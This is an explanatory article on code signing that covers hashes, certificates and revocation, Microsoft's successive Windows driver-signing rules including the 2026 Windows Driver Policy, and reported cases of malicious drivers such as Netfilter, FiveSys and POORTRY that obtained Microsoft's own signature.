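# Operating systems that refuse unsigned code: Windows drivers, Apple notarization, Android apps, and what they imply for AI models

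## What a signature proves and what it means to enforce one

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that a verifier can tell which key signed it and whether it has changed since. Publishers adopted it in the 1990s, when users began downloading programs from the internet instead of buying them boxed in shops. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing*, a guide for developers from the early days of downloadable software, explains that a download lacks the brand and known seller that come with a boxed program, and that someone may have altered it on the way.

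On some systems, users can check a signature or ignore it. Others refuse to run code that lacks a signature they accept. Windows applies this rule to drivers and iOS applies it to every app, while macOS and Android each have their own version. People now download AI models much as they download programs, which raises the question of whether the sites that host models, or the software that loads them, could refuse unsigned ones too.

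### From a file to a signature

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba. Changing one byte, to make it "Hello", gives digits beginning 185f8db3.

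A published hash is enough to reveal accidental damage, but it does little to stop an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash. Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature* explains that the check is only as reliable as the stored hash, so the signature protects that hash.

To sign a file, the signer needs a key pair: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. In Microsoft's account, the signer hashes the file, encrypts the hash with the private key and sends the result with the file as the signature. The recipient hashes the file, decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the two values. Signers encrypt the hash rather than the whole file because public-key algorithms are too slow for long documents.

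With small numbers, the arithmetic can be done by hand. Suppose a file contains the text "hello" and a toy hash adds up the values of its five bytes (104 + 101 + 108 + 108 + 111 = 532), divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 4. The example uses an RSA key pair whose public key is the exponent 3 and whose private key is the exponent 7, both used with remainders after division by 33.

1. The signer raises the hash to the power 7. 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The signature is 16.
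2. The verifier raises the signature to the power 3. 16³ is 4,096, which leaves 4. The file also hashes to 4, so the signature is valid.
3. Someone changes the first byte, and the file now reads "Hello". Its bytes add up to 500, which leaves 5. The signature still yields 4, and verification fails.

To repair the forgery, the attacker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The holder of the private key can calculate it immediately (5⁷ leaves 14), but anyone else has to search for it, which takes a minute with 33 and is infeasible with a real key. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the industry rules for commercial certificates, require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, or over 900 decimal digits. They also permit elliptic-curve keys, which achieve the same result with a different equation.

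The toy hash has a worse flaw than the toy key. "olleh" has the same bytes as "hello" in another order, so it has the same sum, and the signature 16 is valid for both. A signature covers a file only through its hash, so any signature for one file is also valid for every other file with the same hash. Researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the Forum has barred certificate authorities from using that older hash function since 2021.

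### Certificates and the root of trust

So far we have assumed that the verifier already knows the right public key. If it doesn't, an attacker could sign "Hello" with his own key and supply the matching public key, and the signature would pass the check. The verifier therefore needs some reason to believe that a key belongs to whoever is named as the signer.

A certificate links a publisher's name to its public key. The publisher sends both to a certificate authority (CA), a company that checks the applicant's identity. The CA puts the name and key into a message and signs it with its own private key. The message and signature together are the certificate. For an extended validation (EV) certificate, the CA makes stricter checks on the applicant company, including whether it legally exists, where it does business and whether it is operating.

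The verifier now needs only the CA's public key. That key may sit in a certificate from a higher CA, and so on up a chain that ends at a key the verifier accepts without further proof, called the root of trust. Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) call these keys "trust anchors" in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency. They write that an anchor's trustworthiness depends on how it was installed and how the platform stores and manages it. Root keys mostly sign the certificates of other CAs and rarely code itself, so that the theft of a lower key leaves the root intact. The white paper also advises against permanent anchors, because a platform has no remedy if it cannot replace a compromised one.

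In practice, the root of trust is a list on the user's machine. Microsoft's *Digital Signatures* gives three conditions under which Windows accepts a file's integrity and publisher: the decrypted hash matches the file, the publisher's certificate is in a store of trusted publishers, and the root certificate of the publisher's CA is in a store of trusted roots. The first condition is a mathematical check, but the other two depend on who is allowed to edit those stores.

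A root of trust can also work without a CA. The Linux documentation's *Kernel module signing facility* describes default settings under which the build process for the kernel (the core of the operating system) generates a key pair, signs the kernel's loadable modules with the private key and compiles the public key into the kernel. A new key can be added to this built-in keyring later only if a key already there has signed it. Android avoids CAs in a different way, by accepting certificates that developers sign themselves.

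### Timestamps and revocation

The CA/Browser Forum limits code signing certificates issued since 1 March 2026 to 460 days, down from 39 months. Programs stay in use for much longer. To keep a signature usable after the certificate expires, the signer sends it to a timestamp authority, a separate service that adds the time and its own signature. A verifier can then confirm that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, and accept the code years later.

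Revocation is the withdrawal of trust from a certificate or a signed item after it has been issued. A CA revokes certificates by publishing a list of those it has revoked or by answering online queries about them. Under the Forum's rules, a CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours once it has evidence that someone else obtained the private key, or reasonable assurance that the certificate was used to sign "Suspect Code". Suspect Code includes both malware and code with serious vulnerabilities, so an honest publisher may have signed it. If a CA determines that a publisher signed such code on purpose, the rules bar it from issuing that publisher another certificate.

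One certificate can cover many programs, so revoking it may invalidate the signatures on all of them, "some of which could be perfectly sound", according to the Forum's text. To limit this, the CA can choose the date from which the revocation applies. Suppose a publisher signs and timestamps version 1 of a program in January, a thief copies the key in March, the publisher signs version 2 in May, and the CA learns of the theft in June. If the CA dates the revocation to March, version 1 remains valid and everything the thief signed fails, since the thief cannot get a January timestamp from an honest authority. Version 2 also fails, although nothing is wrong with it, and the publisher has to sign it again with a new key.

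Revocation is also slower than the 24-hour rule suggests. CAs must reissue their lists of revoked publisher certificates at least every seven days, and each list can remain valid for up to ten days. A verifier that relies on a stored copy can therefore keep accepting a revoked certificate for over a week, and one that never checks the list will accept it indefinitely. The rules also let a CA postpone revocation at a platform maker's request if immediate revocation could do wide damage. Cooper and colleagues write that weak revocation makes a stolen signing key more dangerous.

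### Four questions a check can answer

People tend to confuse "this program has a valid signature" with four separate assurances: that the file has not changed, that a known party signed it, that somebody inspected it, and that it is safe to run.

Signatures are strongest as proof that code hasn't changed since it was signed, but that proof extends only to what the signature covers. A Linux kernel module's signature covers the whole module, including its debugging information, so removing that information after signing breaks the signature. Authenticode, the signature format for Windows programs, covers the executable code but leaves out parts of the file so that publishers can add more signatures and timestamps. Because those parts can change without invalidating the signature, Microsoft claims that Authenticode provides code integrity, not file integrity.

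A signature shows which key signed the code, and the certificate links that key to a name, but neither identifies the person who used the key. If a thief signs malware with a company's key, Windows traces the signature to the company, and the malware seems to come from a legitimate publisher, as Microsoft's *Managing the Digital Signature or Code Signing Keys* warns. To make such theft harder, the CA/Browser Forum has required publishers since June 2023 to keep their private keys in certified hardware or with a service that does so for them.

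A signature does not by itself show that anyone inspected the code. A CA examines applicants, not programs, and the CA/Browser Forum states that its certificates identify only the publisher and no particular piece of software. A signature can be evidence of inspection only if the key holder has a policy of inspecting code before signing it. Cooper and colleagues note that the maker of the operating system does not vet applications that independent publishers sign themselves, whereas an app store does some vetting before it signs an app. The two signatures can be mathematically identical. The store's carries more information only because the store has promised to inspect apps before signing them, and only to the extent that it does so.

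A signature does not prove that code is safe, and the makers of signing systems say so. Microsoft writes that Authenticode "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". The manual for APT, which installs software on Debian Linux and related systems, explains that trusting an archive means trusting its maintainer and does not mean that its packages are free of malicious code. Someone who writes malware can sign it, and code with an accidental security hole still passes verification. Microsoft did argue that signing helps indirectly, because it makes publishers accountable and accountability deters misconduct. This is plausible for a company with a reputation to lose, but accountability does little to deter someone who signs with a stolen key or through a company set up for the purpose.

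### Optional and enforced verification

A signature that nobody checks protects nobody. Verification is optional when the user may check, and enforced when the system refuses by default.

The Linux kernel can treat module signatures as optional or required. In what its documentation calls "permissive" mode, the kernel loads an unsigned module but marks itself and the module as tainted. In "restrictive" mode, it loads only modules with a valid signature from a key it holds, and returns an error for the rest. Even in permissive mode, the kernel rejects a signed module if it has the key and the signature does not match. But an attacker who has altered a signed module can get around this check by removing the signature, because the kernel then treats the module as unsigned and loads it. Optional checking therefore mostly stops attackers who leave the old signature in place.

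A system enforces signatures if it rejects unsigned code by default, even if the user can override that. APT, for example, will not download data from an unsigned repository unless the administrator changes a setting. The rule is stricter on iPhones, where all executable code must be signed with an Apple-issued certificate, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*.

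A *signing gatekeeper* is any party whose software refuses code in this way. The word "gatekeeper" has two other senses. *Gatekeeper*, with a capital, is a macOS feature. A *designated gatekeeper* is a company that the European Commission has given that legal status under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Apple makes Gatekeeper and is both a signing gatekeeper and a designated gatekeeper.

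### Where refusal can happen

A system can check a signature at several moments between the developer and the running program, and the choice determines what escapes the check.

- **Upload.** Debian's archive takes a new package only if a key from its ring of maintainers has signed it. This protects everyone who downloads from the archive and does nothing for people who get the file elsewhere.
- **Download.** APT refuses data from unsigned repositories at this point. A file that arrives on a USB stick never meets the check.
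- **Installation.** Cooper and colleagues describe devices that install only apps signed with a key under the app store's control.
- **First launch.** When a user opens software from outside the App Store, the Mac's Gatekeeper checks that it comes from an identified developer, that Apple has notarized it (scanned it for known malicious content) and that nobody has altered it, according to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*. It also asks the user to approve the first opening.
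- **Loading into the kernel.** Linux in restrictive mode checks here, inside the kernel, whatever route the module took to the machine.

Late checks are harder to avoid because code has to load before it can do anything. But the verifier on every machine has to enforce them, whereas a single archive can enforce an upload rule for millions of users.

### Five things to ask of a signing gatekeeper

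Signing gatekeepers differ less in their cryptography than in how they answer these questions:

1. Who holds the root of trust?
2. What does anyone inspect before signing?
3. What does the system refuse, and at which point?
4. How can a user override the refusal?
5. How does the gatekeeper withdraw trust once it has given it?

Debian is a fairly neutral test case because it sells nothing through its archive. The root of trust is a set of archive keys that come with the installation. After a maintainer's upload passes its check, the archive removes the maintainer's signature and records the package's hash in an index. It then records the hashes of the indexes in a "Release" file and signs that file with the archive key, so a user's machine can trace any package back to a single signature. APT checks only signatures and hashes, and any review of the code is up to the people who run the archive.

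APT refuses unsigned repositories. An administrator can reduce the refusal to a warning, for all repositories or a particular one, and can silence the warning too. If a repository loses a previously valid signature, APT raises a separate error that the general override does not lift, so an attacker gains less by stripping signatures here than on a permissive Linux kernel. Debian distributes its archive keys in their own package, so an ordinary update can replace them. These measures defend against a tampered network connection or a compromised mirror, but not against an attacker who takes over the master server that signs the packages or obtains the key that signs the Release file.

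## How Windows came to require Microsoft's signature on drivers

A kernel driver is code that runs with full privileges inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Drivers are best known for making printers and graphics cards work, but some applications install them too. Windows confines ordinary programs to "user mode", where they have to go through the kernel to reach the rest of the machine. A malicious kernel driver isn't confined this way. It can hide from security software, manipulate other programs and stay on the machine, according to *Old certificate, new signature*, a July 2023 report from Cisco's security research group, Talos.

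Microsoft has tightened its driver rules in stages. It first required a signature of some kind, and later its own signature on new drivers. In 2026 it began to withdraw trust from older drivers it had never seen.

### Vista and cross-signing

Driver signatures became compulsory with the 64-bit editions of Windows Vista, which went on sale in 2007. The kernel checks each driver as it loads and refuses any without an acceptable signature. A driver that loads while Windows is starting must contain the signature in its own file. Others can rely on a signed catalog, a separate file that lists the hashes of the driver's files. According to Microsoft's *Kernel-Mode Code Signing Requirements*, 32-bit Windows enforces signatures only on drivers that load at startup or stream protected media.

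The signature didn't have to be Microsoft's. For years Microsoft would sign a driver only if the developer sent proof that it had passed Microsoft's tests, and for many kinds of driver no tests existed, as Chappell, in *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers*, explains. Developers of those drivers could use cross-signing, which Microsoft had introduced in the early 2000s:

1. Microsoft issues a "cross-certificate" to a commercial CA that it has vetted, and makes this certificate public.
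2. The developer buys an ordinary code signing certificate from that CA.
3. The developer signs the driver with its own private key and attaches the cross-certificate.
4. When the driver loads, the kernel follows the chain from the developer's certificate to the CA, and from there through the cross-certificate to a Microsoft root.

Under this programme, Microsoft vouched for the certificate authority, which vouched for the developer, and no one except the developer had to examine the driver. Microsoft's Waxman (2026) wrote in *Advancing Windows driver security* that the programme gave "zero assurances" about the security or compatibility of the code. Developers also had to protect their own private keys, and some failed to, so malware circulated under the names of legitimate companies, including prominent ones.

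### Windows 10 and the exceptions for old drivers

In April 2015 Microsoft announced that developers would have to submit all new Windows 10 kernel drivers to its online portal, where Microsoft would sign them. Chappell quotes its two reasons, which were to limit the risk from lost or stolen signing keys and to ensure strong authentication of driver publishers. The change limits the risk from stolen keys because Windows requires a signature made with a key that never leaves Microsoft. A thief who has a developer's key would still have to submit the malware under the developer's name and get Microsoft to sign it.

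Accounts differ on when Microsoft began enforcing the rule. Microsoft (2016) wrote that "technical and ecosystem readiness issues" had kept it from enforcing the requirement, which "remained only a policy statement". Chappell, who studies undocumented parts of Windows, says that the original release of Windows 10 did enforce the rule and that Microsoft quietly relaxed it in the next version, 1511. In both accounts, enforcement was in place from version 1607, in 2016.

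Even then, Windows continued to accept cross-signed drivers in any of three situations:

- The PC had been upgraded from an earlier release of Windows, as opposed to a fresh installation.
- Secure Boot was off. Secure Boot is a firmware feature that starts only boot software signed with a key the firmware trusts.
- The developer's certificate dated from before 29 July 2015, the day Microsoft released Windows 10.

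Microsoft also avoided blocking drivers needed at startup, because a PC might not start without them. Windows let them load and removed them afterwards. Turning Secure Boot off had a larger effect on 32-bit PCs. Before enforcement began, OSR (2015), a consultancy for driver developers, published an interview in which Microsoft's James Murray said that turning it off would let 32-bit Windows load unsigned drivers, while 64-bit Windows would still require some kind of signature.

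These exceptions kept old hardware working, and developers did not have to re-sign anything they had already shipped. Chappell thinks Microsoft gets too little credit for this compatibility. He also found that Windows used settings to decide whether a PC counted as upgraded. Software with administrator rights could change those settings, so malware could use the exception.

The certificate exception was the most useful to attackers. It was meant for old drivers, but Windows cannot reliably tell when a driver was written, so the rule went by the age of the certificate. A company with a certificate from June 2015 could use it to sign a driver written in 2017, and so could anyone who had stolen the certificate's key. The certificates' expiry should have ended the problem within a few years, but attackers forged the signing date so that new drivers appeared to have been signed while the certificate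 was still valid.

Some of the forged signatures listed a false timestamp authority, and Windows loaded the drivers anyway. Talos examined a commercial driver that someone had altered to defeat its copy protection and re-signed with another company's certificate. The signature's details showed a warning, but the driver still worked on Windows 10.

Talos found that attackers had deployed thousands of malicious drivers in this way. One file on a public website held more than a dozen certificates with their private keys, including some from the 2015 leak of data from Hacking Team, a seller of surveillance software. Microsoft blocked every certificate that Talos reported but kept the exception, because removing it would also have blocked the legitimate older drivers it was meant to protect.

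### Two routes to Microsoft's signature

A developer who wants Microsoft to sign a new driver can take one of two routes. For both, the developer must register an EV certificate with Microsoft before submitting anything. Microsoft uses the certificate to identify the developer, then signs the driver with its own key.

On the laboratory-tested route, which is the standard form of signing under the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP), the developer runs tests from Microsoft's Hardware Lab Kit (HLK) and submits the results with the driver. The areas tested include reliability, security, power efficiency and performance. Microsoft scans the submissions for malware but does not see the testing itself.

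With attestation signing, the developer vouches for the driver instead of submitting test results. The developer affirms that it has completely tested the driver, that the driver will not break interoperability, and that it will monitor the driver in use and fix any problems. Microsoft has left the exact measures for that monitoring "to be determined at a later date".

| | Laboratory-tested | Attestation |
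|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the developer | HLK test results | A statement that it has tested the driver |
| EV certificate | Required | Required |
| Where the driver loads | Windows Vista and later, including servers | Desktop editions of Windows 10 and 11 |
| Retail distribution through Windows Update | Yes | No, since March 2023 |

Attestation made sense when Microsoft closed cross-signing to new drivers, because a developer whose driver fitted none of the tests still needed a way to get it signed. Compared with cross-signing, attestation gives Microsoft a copy of the driver and better evidence of who wrote it. It adds much less evidence about whether the driver works properly, and Microsoft states that an attestation signature does not assure compatibility or functionality.

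Microsoft now discourages attestation signing for finished products. On 1 March 2023, it stopped accepting requests to publish attestation-signed drivers to retail users through Windows Update, though firmware packages had until December (Garrettd, 2023, *Updated Attestation Signed Driver Publication Requirements*). According to the announcement, attestation was always a fast path for testing important functions and security fixes. The change affected only publishing, not how the drivers behave on a Windows device, so a developer could still offer an attestation-signed driver on its own website and a customer's PC would load it.

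Microsoft's documentation offers attestation "for testing purposes only", but the kernel on a desktop PC does not enforce that limit. The phrase describes how Microsoft would like developers to use attestation. A driver with an attestation signature loads without the special setup that Microsoft's "preproduction" signature requires, where someone must explicitly configure the device to trust it. Microsoft writes that an attestation signature "indicates that Windows trusts the driver", and that "functionally there is no difference" between attestation and tested signatures. Its requirements for releasing a driver to the public even list attestation as a valid way to obtain a signature.

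Windows Server 2016 and later versions are stricter and load Microsoft-signed device drivers only if they have passed the HLK tests. The kernel can therefore distinguish between the two kinds of signature when Microsoft chooses to enforce the difference.

### The Windows Driver Policy of April 2026

Microsoft ended the cross-signing programme in 2021, and all of its certificates have since expired. Cross-signed drivers continued to load because a timestamped signature can remain valid after its certificate expires. One table in Microsoft's documentation indicates that Windows 10 stopped accepting these drivers at version 1809, but Waxman described them in March 2026 as "still broadly trusted". On 13 March 2026, Microsoft released a preview build to try out a policy that removes trust in cross-signed drivers (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.8068 (Dev Channel)*, 2026). It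 then included the policy in the April update for Windows 11 versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1 and for Windows Server 2025.

The policy does not block anything on the first day. It works in this order:

1. Windows starts in evaluation mode. It logs each driver that the policy would block, but still loads it.
2. Windows counts hours of use and restarts. At launch the thresholds were 100 hours and 3 restarts, or 2 restarts on a server.
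3. If a driver that breaks the policy loads before the PC has reached both thresholds, both counters return to zero.
4. Once the PC reaches both thresholds without a violation, Windows turns on enforcement without asking the user.
5. From then on the kernel loads drivers signed through WHCP and those on an allow list. It blocks other third-party drivers, notifies the user and records the event in a log.

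The allow list covers cross-signed drivers that Microsoft considers reputable and that many people still use. To help choose them, Microsoft used billions of records, spanning two years, of the drivers that Windows machines load. Microsoft included the restarts because some drivers load only at startup and others only while the machine is running, and it wanted to observe both.

This design enforces the policy first on the PCs where it is least likely to break anything. On those PCs, an attacker can no longer load a driver signed with an old stolen certificate unless the allow list covers it. A PC that regularly uses an unlisted old driver gains no protection and still accepts every other cross-signed driver. If a PC is already infected with malware that includes a cross-signed driver and loads it at each start, that driver keeps resetting the counters, which prevents the policy that would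 block it from taking effect. The policy also does not stop legitimate drivers with exploitable flaws if they have a WHCP signature.

According to Waxman's updated announcement, Microsoft has since raised the threshold from 100 hours to 250, with effect from the update of 9 June 2026. The number of restarts is unchanged. Neither the announcement nor Microsoft's support page for users, *The Windows Driver Policy*, states how many PCs have reached enforcement, how many drivers have been blocked or how long the allow list is. Without these figures, outsiders cannot easily judge how much protection the policy has provided.

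### A PC that needs one old driver every month

Waxman wrote that evaluation mode would spare systems that use an old driver for legitimate but infrequent purposes. That depends on how long the driver goes unused.

Suppose an office PC is used for 8 hours on each of 22 working days a month, 176 hours in all, and restarted twice a week. On the first working day of each month, its owner connects an old measuring instrument whose driver is cross-signed and not on the allow list. Each time that driver loads, the counters reset to zero.

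The PC passed the original threshold of 100 hours on the 13th working day. It had already restarted more than three times, so Windows began to enforce the policy, and the instrument did not work the next month. The owner had no warning because the driver had loaded normally in evaluation mode. With the threshold at 250 hours, the PC reaches only 176 hours before the driver loads again, so Windows never enforces the policy and the instrument keeps working.

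The higher threshold would not help someone who connects the instrument once a quarter, because three months of office use come to 528 hours and the PC passes 250 on the 32nd working day. A PC that is always on accumulates about 720 hours a month and passes 250 in under eleven days, if hours when nobody is at the keyboard count. (Microsoft's support page uses both "system uptime" and "active use", so it is unclear whether they do.) But if that PC restarts only once a month, for updates, the monthly driver resets its counter before it reaches three restarts, and the PC stays in evaluation mode.

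An owner whose driver is blocked can look for a newer version with a WHCP signature, but there may be none if the manufacturer has stopped updating the product. When Microsoft announced the policy, Techzine reported that some older hardware might stop working for this reason. Developers raised the same worry in *Advancing Windows driver security + The Windows Driver Policy*, a discussion on OSR's forum. One called the policy "a nightmare for the many legacy hardware devices" whose drivers had been running without problems, and expected it to drive more small companies out of the Windows market.

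### Switching the policy off, or replacing it

Windows has no setting to exempt a single driver, so the owner of the measuring instrument can only switch off the whole policy. Microsoft has made switching it off much easier since April.

At first Microsoft stored the policy on the disk partition that the PC starts from, where Windows' early startup code protected it. To remove it, an administrator had to restart the PC, turn off Secure Boot in the firmware menu, delete the policy files and turn Secure Boot on again. Microsoft said it required these manual steps so that malware running with administrator rights could not tamper with the policy.

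In an entry dated 22 July in *June 23, 2026—KB5095093 (OS Builds 26200.8737 and 26100.8737) Preview* (2026), Microsoft acknowledged that the policy could prevent people from recovering a PC, reinstalling its operating system or starting it from older recovery media. The fix "changes the policy enforcement type". A day later Microsoft listed the same fix for version 26H1. On PCs with the July update, an administrator can remove the policy with a single command and a restart, without turning off Secure Boot.

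Microsoft says the fix maintains the driver protections on enforced devices. It does as long as nobody removes the policy, but malware with administrator rights could presumably run the same command, so the safeguard against such malware appears to be gone. That matters because an attacker generally needs administrator rights to install a driver. The policy still stops an attacker who doesn't think to remove it or can't wait for a restart, and removing it may leave traces that security software can detect.

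Organisations that control the Secure Boot keys in their machines' firmware can also write their own policy listing the driver signers they trust. They sign the policy with one of those keys, so the root of trust belongs to the device's owner. Microsoft's *Custom kernel signers* presents this as a solution for classified or isolated networks that cannot send drivers to Microsoft, and for companies that write drivers only for their own use.

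The procedure is deliberately difficult. The organisation has to enrol its key in the firmware, deploy the signed policy and then reset Windows, because the feature does not take effect on a system already in use. If the Windows Driver Policy is active, the organisation must also remove it, or it will block the organisation's own drivers. If someone later deletes the signed policy without a valid replacement, Windows fails to start. Home editions of Windows do not support the feature, so it is little use to someone with one old device.

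### Do attestation-signed drivers still load?

Microsoft's support page for the new policy allows "drivers properly signed through the Microsoft WHCP certification process" and tells developers to run the HLK tests, but it doesn't mention attestation. Read literally, the page could mean that Windows now blocks every driver without test results, which would affect many more developers than the end of cross-signing. Someone asked about this in the OSR forum discussion. Another participant replied that the announcement did not address it, and by May 2026 nobody from Microsoft had answered there.

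The confusion comes partly from the name. Microsoft sometimes uses "WHCP" for the tested route alone, as when Garrettd contrasts it with attestation, but elsewhere it tells developers to submit drivers for attestation "through" WHCP. The older term "WHQL", from the name of Microsoft's testing laboratories, caused the same confusion. Chappell found in 2018 that the parts of Windows that enforce a WHQL signature ordinarily accepted an attestation signature too, although many developers thought the term meant their drivers had to pass the tests.

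Most of the evidence suggests that attestation-signed drivers still load on desktop PCs. Microsoft describes the 2026 policy as removing trust from cross-signed drivers, and attestation-signed drivers are not cross-signed, since Microsoft itself signs them. Microsoft has also kept maintaining the attestation route. In October 2025, *Driver Isolation Ruleset Changes for WHCP and Attestation Submissions* (Cymoki, 2025) announced stricter checks on driver packages for both routes. A Microsoft notice reposted on a Windows forum, *Microsoft Extending Publishing Blocklist Enforcement During Driver Signing*, describes a further check for unreliable files that also applies to attestation submissions. Microsoft would have little reason to build these checks for a signature that Windows was about to reject.

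None of this is a statement from Microsoft about the new policy, so a developer who depends on attestation would be wise to test a driver on a PC in enforcement mode. If attestation-signed drivers do load, the policy has removed default trust from code that Microsoft never received, but desktop PCs still accept code that Microsoft signed based on a developer's promise.

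## Malicious drivers that Microsoft itself signed

After Microsoft began signing drivers itself, attackers could no longer get a new driver accepted just by stealing a developer's key, but they could still submit a malicious driver and hope Microsoft would sign it. Between 2021 and 2023, security companies reported well over a hundred malicious drivers that had obtained Microsoft's signature. Each time, Microsoft found that someone had abused developer accounts rather than broken into its own systems.

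### Netfilter and FiveSys

In June 2021 an automated alert at G DATA, a German security company, flagged a driver called Netfilter. Staff suspected a false alarm because Microsoft had signed the file, but G DATA's *Microsoft signed a malicious Netfilter rootkit* (2021) reports that it was a rootkit, malware that works from inside the operating system. Netfilter redirected traffic for a list of internet addresses to a server the attackers chose, and it could update itself. Some of the text in the file was encoded, which is odd for a driver but not proof of malice. The oldest related sample had a signature from March 2021.

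Microsoft replied that a third party had built the drivers and that someone had submitted them through its hardware compatibility programme, WHCP. It suspended the account, reviewed the account's other submissions and published a list of more than 70 malicious files. It said the attackers were targeting gamers in China and used the driver to fake their location. Microsoft did not explain what its checks had covered or why the driver passed them, but it promised an update on how it was "refining our partner access policies, validation and the signing process".

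Microsoft also pointed out that an attacker needs administrator rights to install such a driver, or has to persuade the user to install it. This is true of all the cases below, but only partly reassuring, because driver signing is valuable largely for keeping intruders who already have administrator rights out of the kernel, where they could more easily disable security software.

A few months later Bitdefender, a Romanian security company, described FiveSys, a second rootkit with Microsoft's signature. According to *Digitally-Signed Rootkits are Back*, by Istrate, Biro and colleagues, FiveSys had circulated since late 2020 and infected only computers in China. It sent web traffic through the attackers' server, and Bitdefender assumed the aim was to steal gamers' passwords and hijack their purchases. The rootkit also blocked files signed with any of 68 stolen or leaked certificates, apparently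 to keep rival malware off the machine. Microsoft revoked the signature soon after Bitdefender reported the driver.

Bitdefender did not identify who submitted FiveSys. Istrate and colleagues argue that Microsoft's rule makes submitters harder to identify, because the signature on a new driver is Microsoft's and no longer identifies the developer. Later investigators found that Microsoft's signature does contain a field naming the publisher that requested it, although someone who looks only at the signer sees "Microsoft".

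### POORTRY and the disclosures of December 2022

The drivers reported in 2022 did more damage, because criminals used them to switch off security software during attacks on companies. Sophos, a British security company, found one while responding to an intrusion at a customer. The attackers had left behind the driver and a "loader", an ordinary program that installed the driver and specified which security programs it should shut down. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) links the attack to the group behind the Cuba ransomware, because the loader was a variant of one that attackers had used before deploying Cuba. Sophos expelled the intruders before they could run any ransomware.

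*Driving Through Defenses* (2022), by the US security company SentinelOne, calls the driver POORTRY and its loader STONESTOP. SentinelOne had found them in intrusions at telecommunications, outsourcing and financial companies. In some of these, the intruders wanted to offer SIM swapping (taking over other people's phone numbers). A separate group used a similar Microsoft-signed driver before deploying Hive ransomware against a medical organisation. The hashes the two companies published show that the driver in Sophos's case was identical to one of the three versions SentinelOne analysed.

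Sophos found 11 related drivers. Seven had Microsoft's signature, and the rest were signed with certificates from two Chinese companies and the chip maker NVIDIA, whose certificate had leaked. Sophos concluded that the attackers were "moving up the trust pyramid" from stolen certificates to Microsoft's own signature. But three of the Microsoft-signed drivers appeared on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, in August 2022, and the NVIDIA-signed one appeared there in September. An upload date shows only when someone shared a file, so the drivers may have been signed in a different order. The attackers may also have used several kinds of signature at once.

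SentinelOne extracted the names of the requesting publishers from two of the Microsoft signatures. One was Luck Bigger Technology Co., Ltd and the other was a network technology company in Dalian, China. These names do not prove that either company wrote the malware or knew about it, since someone else could have used the company's identity.

Microsoft had noticed part of the problem itself. According to Microsoft (2022), it suspended the accounts in early October because someone had submitted another malicious driver on 29 September. SentinelOne, Sophos and Mandiant, a company that investigates intrusions, reported their findings on 19 October. Suspending the accounts did nothing about the drivers that Microsoft had already signed for them. Microsoft revoked trust in those drivers on 13 December, eight weeks after the reports, and published its advisory the same day.

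### The revocations of July 2023

The signatures in the December drivers led Sophos to many more. As Brandt (2023), in *Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling*, reports, the company found 133 malicious drivers in the following weeks, some dating back to April 2021. They were of two kinds:

| Purpose | Signed by Microsoft | Signed with another company's certificate | Unsigned |
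|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling security software | 68 | 13 | 0 |
| Rootkit | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 16 |

Microsoft had signed three quarters of the drivers, or 85% of those with any signature. Sophos collected the drivers by following up ones it already knew, so these shares are not estimates for malicious drivers in general. The unsigned rootkits were variations of one of the signed ones, and Sophos's analysts suspected that the attackers later submitted unsigned files like these for signing.

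Sophos reported the drivers on 9 February 2023, and Trend Micro and Cisco later sent more reports. Microsoft (2023) again found that several developer accounts had submitted malicious drivers, and suspended the accounts. Its antivirus software could detect the files from 2 March, but many of the signatures remained valid until the Windows update of 11 July, five months after Sophos's report. Until that update, PCs with other security software depended on that software to recognise the drivers.

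Microsoft withdrew trust from the drivers by adding them to a revocation list that comes with Windows and that users cannot turn off. Under cross-signing, a CA could revoke a single developer's certificate, but Microsoft signs drivers from many developers with the same certificate. Revoking it would also have blocked legitimate drivers, so Microsoft had to identify the malicious ones individually, and could do so only for those that somebody had found.

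One later report, Trend Micro's *Hunting for a New Stealthy Universal Rootkit Loader*, attributes a new rootkit to the group behind FiveSys because the two rootkits shared code and servers and infected only machines in China. The new rootkit's variants fell into eight main clusters based on the publishers named in their signatures. Trend Micro reported the variants to Microsoft in June 2023, two years after Netfilter.

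### Where the procedure failed

Mandiant found that the 2022 attackers had abused attestation signing, the route that requires no laboratory tests. The attackers met all of its requirements, at least on paper.

The identity check happens before Microsoft is involved. Exclusive Networks' *I Solemnly Swear My Driver Is Up to No Good*, a distributor's summary of Mandiant's report, explains that attestation leaves it to certificate authorities (CAs) to verify who the developer is. Microsoft relies on their answer, although CAs examine applicants, not drivers. Mandiant, quoted in *A Clear and Present Danger Lurking in Win 10/11*, a thread on a security company's forum, says that attestation takes the trust granted by a CA and transfers it to a file with Microsoft's signature.

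According to Group-IB, a security company that sells threat intelligence, a CA must confirm that an applicant for an EV certificate is a registered company with a verified address, a listed telephone number and control of its internet domain. The company must also have operated for at least three years or provide a letter from a bank, lawyer or accountant. Staff at the CA review the documents and telephone the applicant. Group-IB considers this too dependent on paperwork and recommends that applicants appear in person. That would make fraud more expensive, but it would also burden small developers, and a criminal group could still pay someone to attend.

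Microsoft's malware scan was the only step that checked for malicious code. Microsoft has not published how the scan works, so outsiders can only infer why it failed. Many of the drivers were "packed", meaning that software had disguised their contents until they ran. Some honest publishers pack programs to protect them from copying, but Brandt notes that most legitimate drivers are not packed. The attackers also seem to have made dozens of variants from one original, so recognising one file would not necessarily have exposed the others.

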